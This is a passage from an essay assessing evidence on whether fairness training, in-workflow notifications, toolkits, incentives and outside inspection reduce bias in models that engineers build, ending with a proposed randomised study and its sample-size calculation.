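Later experiments have been much smaller and have mostly tested help that appears while engineers work. For *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), Harrison, Bryson and colleagues built a tool that watches a data scientist's code and sends notifications about protected attributes, proxies, missing data and differences in performance between groups. They asked 51 data scientists to build loan models and assigned them to receive notifications throughout the work, only at the end or never. The notifications led people to deal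 with missing data, avoid protected attributes as inputs and reduce differences in performance between groups.

This is encouraging because the researchers examined the models as well as the participants' opinions. But three equal groups would have only 17 people each. An experiment that small is likely to detect a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for the effect of a notification. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overstate it, because they usually miss modest effects.

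*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* describes a test in which 34 people had ten minutes to build a model from mortgage data. Some saw a notice whenever they selected a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and charts explaining the model afterwards. They included significantly fewer sensitive attributes than people who saw only performance figures, but that does not necessarily mean their models were fairer. The health-care algorithm never used race and still passed over sicker Black patients, so a notice that only gets people to leave out race may do little apart from reassuring them.

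Wall and colleagues tried two other interventions, short motivating stories and a fairness toolkit called Aequitas, with 12 data scientists. They recorded the order in which people took the steps in building a model. A study of 12 people can't reliably measure a change in bias, but recording the order of steps could be useful in a larger study because it would show whether someone checked the groups before choosing a model or only after defending it.

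Fairness toolkits are easier to install than to use well. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to think aloud while they learned and used the toolkits, then checked the results with an anonymous survey. They concluded that the toolkits should do more to help people relate a measure to its context, explain it to colleagues and work on it together. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and colleagues (2025) found misconceptions and questionable practices among developers, whose concerns and practices followed no common standard.

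Engineers can then treat a measure as a formality. An engineer might run a toolkit's default comparison, see an impact ratio of 0.90 and write "fairness: passed" in the release notes. The hiring models that Bommasani and colleagues studied had a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but failed in 136 positions. A toolkit runs the comparison it is set up to run, so the engineer needs to know that each job should be tested separately. More charts may not help. *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces* cites research by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists struggled to read the output of tools meant to explain models.

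### Teaching managers that bias is inevitable

Training can also push decisions in the wrong direction. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave about 500 Americans with management experience two business cases, one on hiring and one on lending. In both, the algorithm produced smaller disparities than the existing process, though not all participants saw that comparison. Between the cases, some participants read an opinion article arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, while others read one arguing that an imperfect algorithm may still be less biased than people.

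The first article lowered recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the second raised them by 0.19. Readers of the first also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, and were less inclined to compare the algorithm with the existing process. In a second experiment, the researchers presented the same argument either in plain language and attributed to a sociologist, or with mathematical notation and attributed to a physicist. The notation and credentials shifted recommendations by 0.21 standard deviations when the argument was against the algorithm and by 0.27 when it was in favour.

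These are stated intentions about imaginary companies, so they are weaker evidence than the field experiment. They do suggest that a course that covers only scandals could lead a manager to reject a system that is fairer than the staff it would replace. Each case study should include the results of the alternative, even when the alternative is human loan officers.

A footnote in the paper also describes simple reminders as among the most effective ways to encourage engineers to improve fairness. Two of the paper's authors worked on the field experiment, but its results support a narrower claim, that reminders improve accuracy. The results are a better guide than the footnote for anyone designing a course around reminders.

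### Training compared with other remedies

The case for better data is the strongest, because it rests on a randomised comparison of finished algorithms. Training is still useful, though. The researchers in the experiment knew what was wrong with the flawed file and gave some engineers a good one, but at work somebody has to notice the flaw, explain it and persuade a manager to pay for another file. A lender could reasonably spend most of its budget on data and train the people who choose it.

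Incentives cost less. The lender could score its engineers on how well their models perform on a test file with enough people from each group and checked labels. An engineer who improved the model for group B would then get credit. This also avoids a weakness of fairness bonuses, which reward engineers for whichever measure the company happened to choose.

Default tools reach people who have forgotten their training or never had any. They work best on mechanical mistakes, such as deleting incomplete records when that removes a fifth of one group, and help much less when the label is wrong.

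The evidence for outside inspection is testimony. Staff at US lenders told Black and colleagues that they did much of their testing because of examiners, which is credible, but an experiment would be better evidence. A regulator could run one by choosing at random which firms to examine first and comparing their models with those of the other firms a year later. Inspection probably also makes training more valuable, since engineers who expect an examiner have a reason to use what the course taught, but nobody has measured this effect.

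### A study that could settle the matter

A study of whether training changes what engineers build would need to teach them properly, wait, and then measure bias in something they build without knowing that bias is the point. Half the participants, chosen at random, would take a two-day practical course on bias. The rest would spend two days on another subject, such as data security, and take the bias course after the study ended. Six months later, everyone would build a model to screen loan applicants from a dataset with an unrepresentative sample and a doubtful label, using whatever AI agents they normally use.

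The main outcome would be the gap between groups' true positive rates, measured on a large, representative test set whose labels the researchers had checked. The researchers would also report accuracy and each group's true positive rate, so that engineers couldn't succeed by closing the gap in a way that made the model worse for everyone. Some engineers should receive data without bias, to test whether the course leads people to "correct" bias that isn't there.

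The number of engineers depends on how much the results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, when individual results have a standard deviation $\sigma$, a study needs about

$$n = 15.7 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each. Suppose the gaps in engineers' models have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a course would be worth its cost if it cut the average gap by 2 points. The study needs about 141 engineers in each group. Colleagues talk, however, so the researchers should assign whole departments to one course or the other. With five engineers from each department and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number rises by 40%, to about 200 in each group, or 400 engineers from 80 departments.

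The researchers could tell half the departments in advance that an outsider would inspect their models. The same 400 engineers would then be enough to estimate the average effects of both training and inspection. Testing whether training works better when people expect an inspection would take about 1,600 engineers, if the difference to detect were again 2 points. The researchers should also follow the systems each department releases over the next year, because engineers in an experiment don't have a product manager pressing them to meet deadlines.

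A large company could test whether training changes what its own engineers build. It can seldom train everyone at once, so it could choose at random who goes first and compare the two groups' work before training the second. Before anyone knows the result, the company should agree to publish it.
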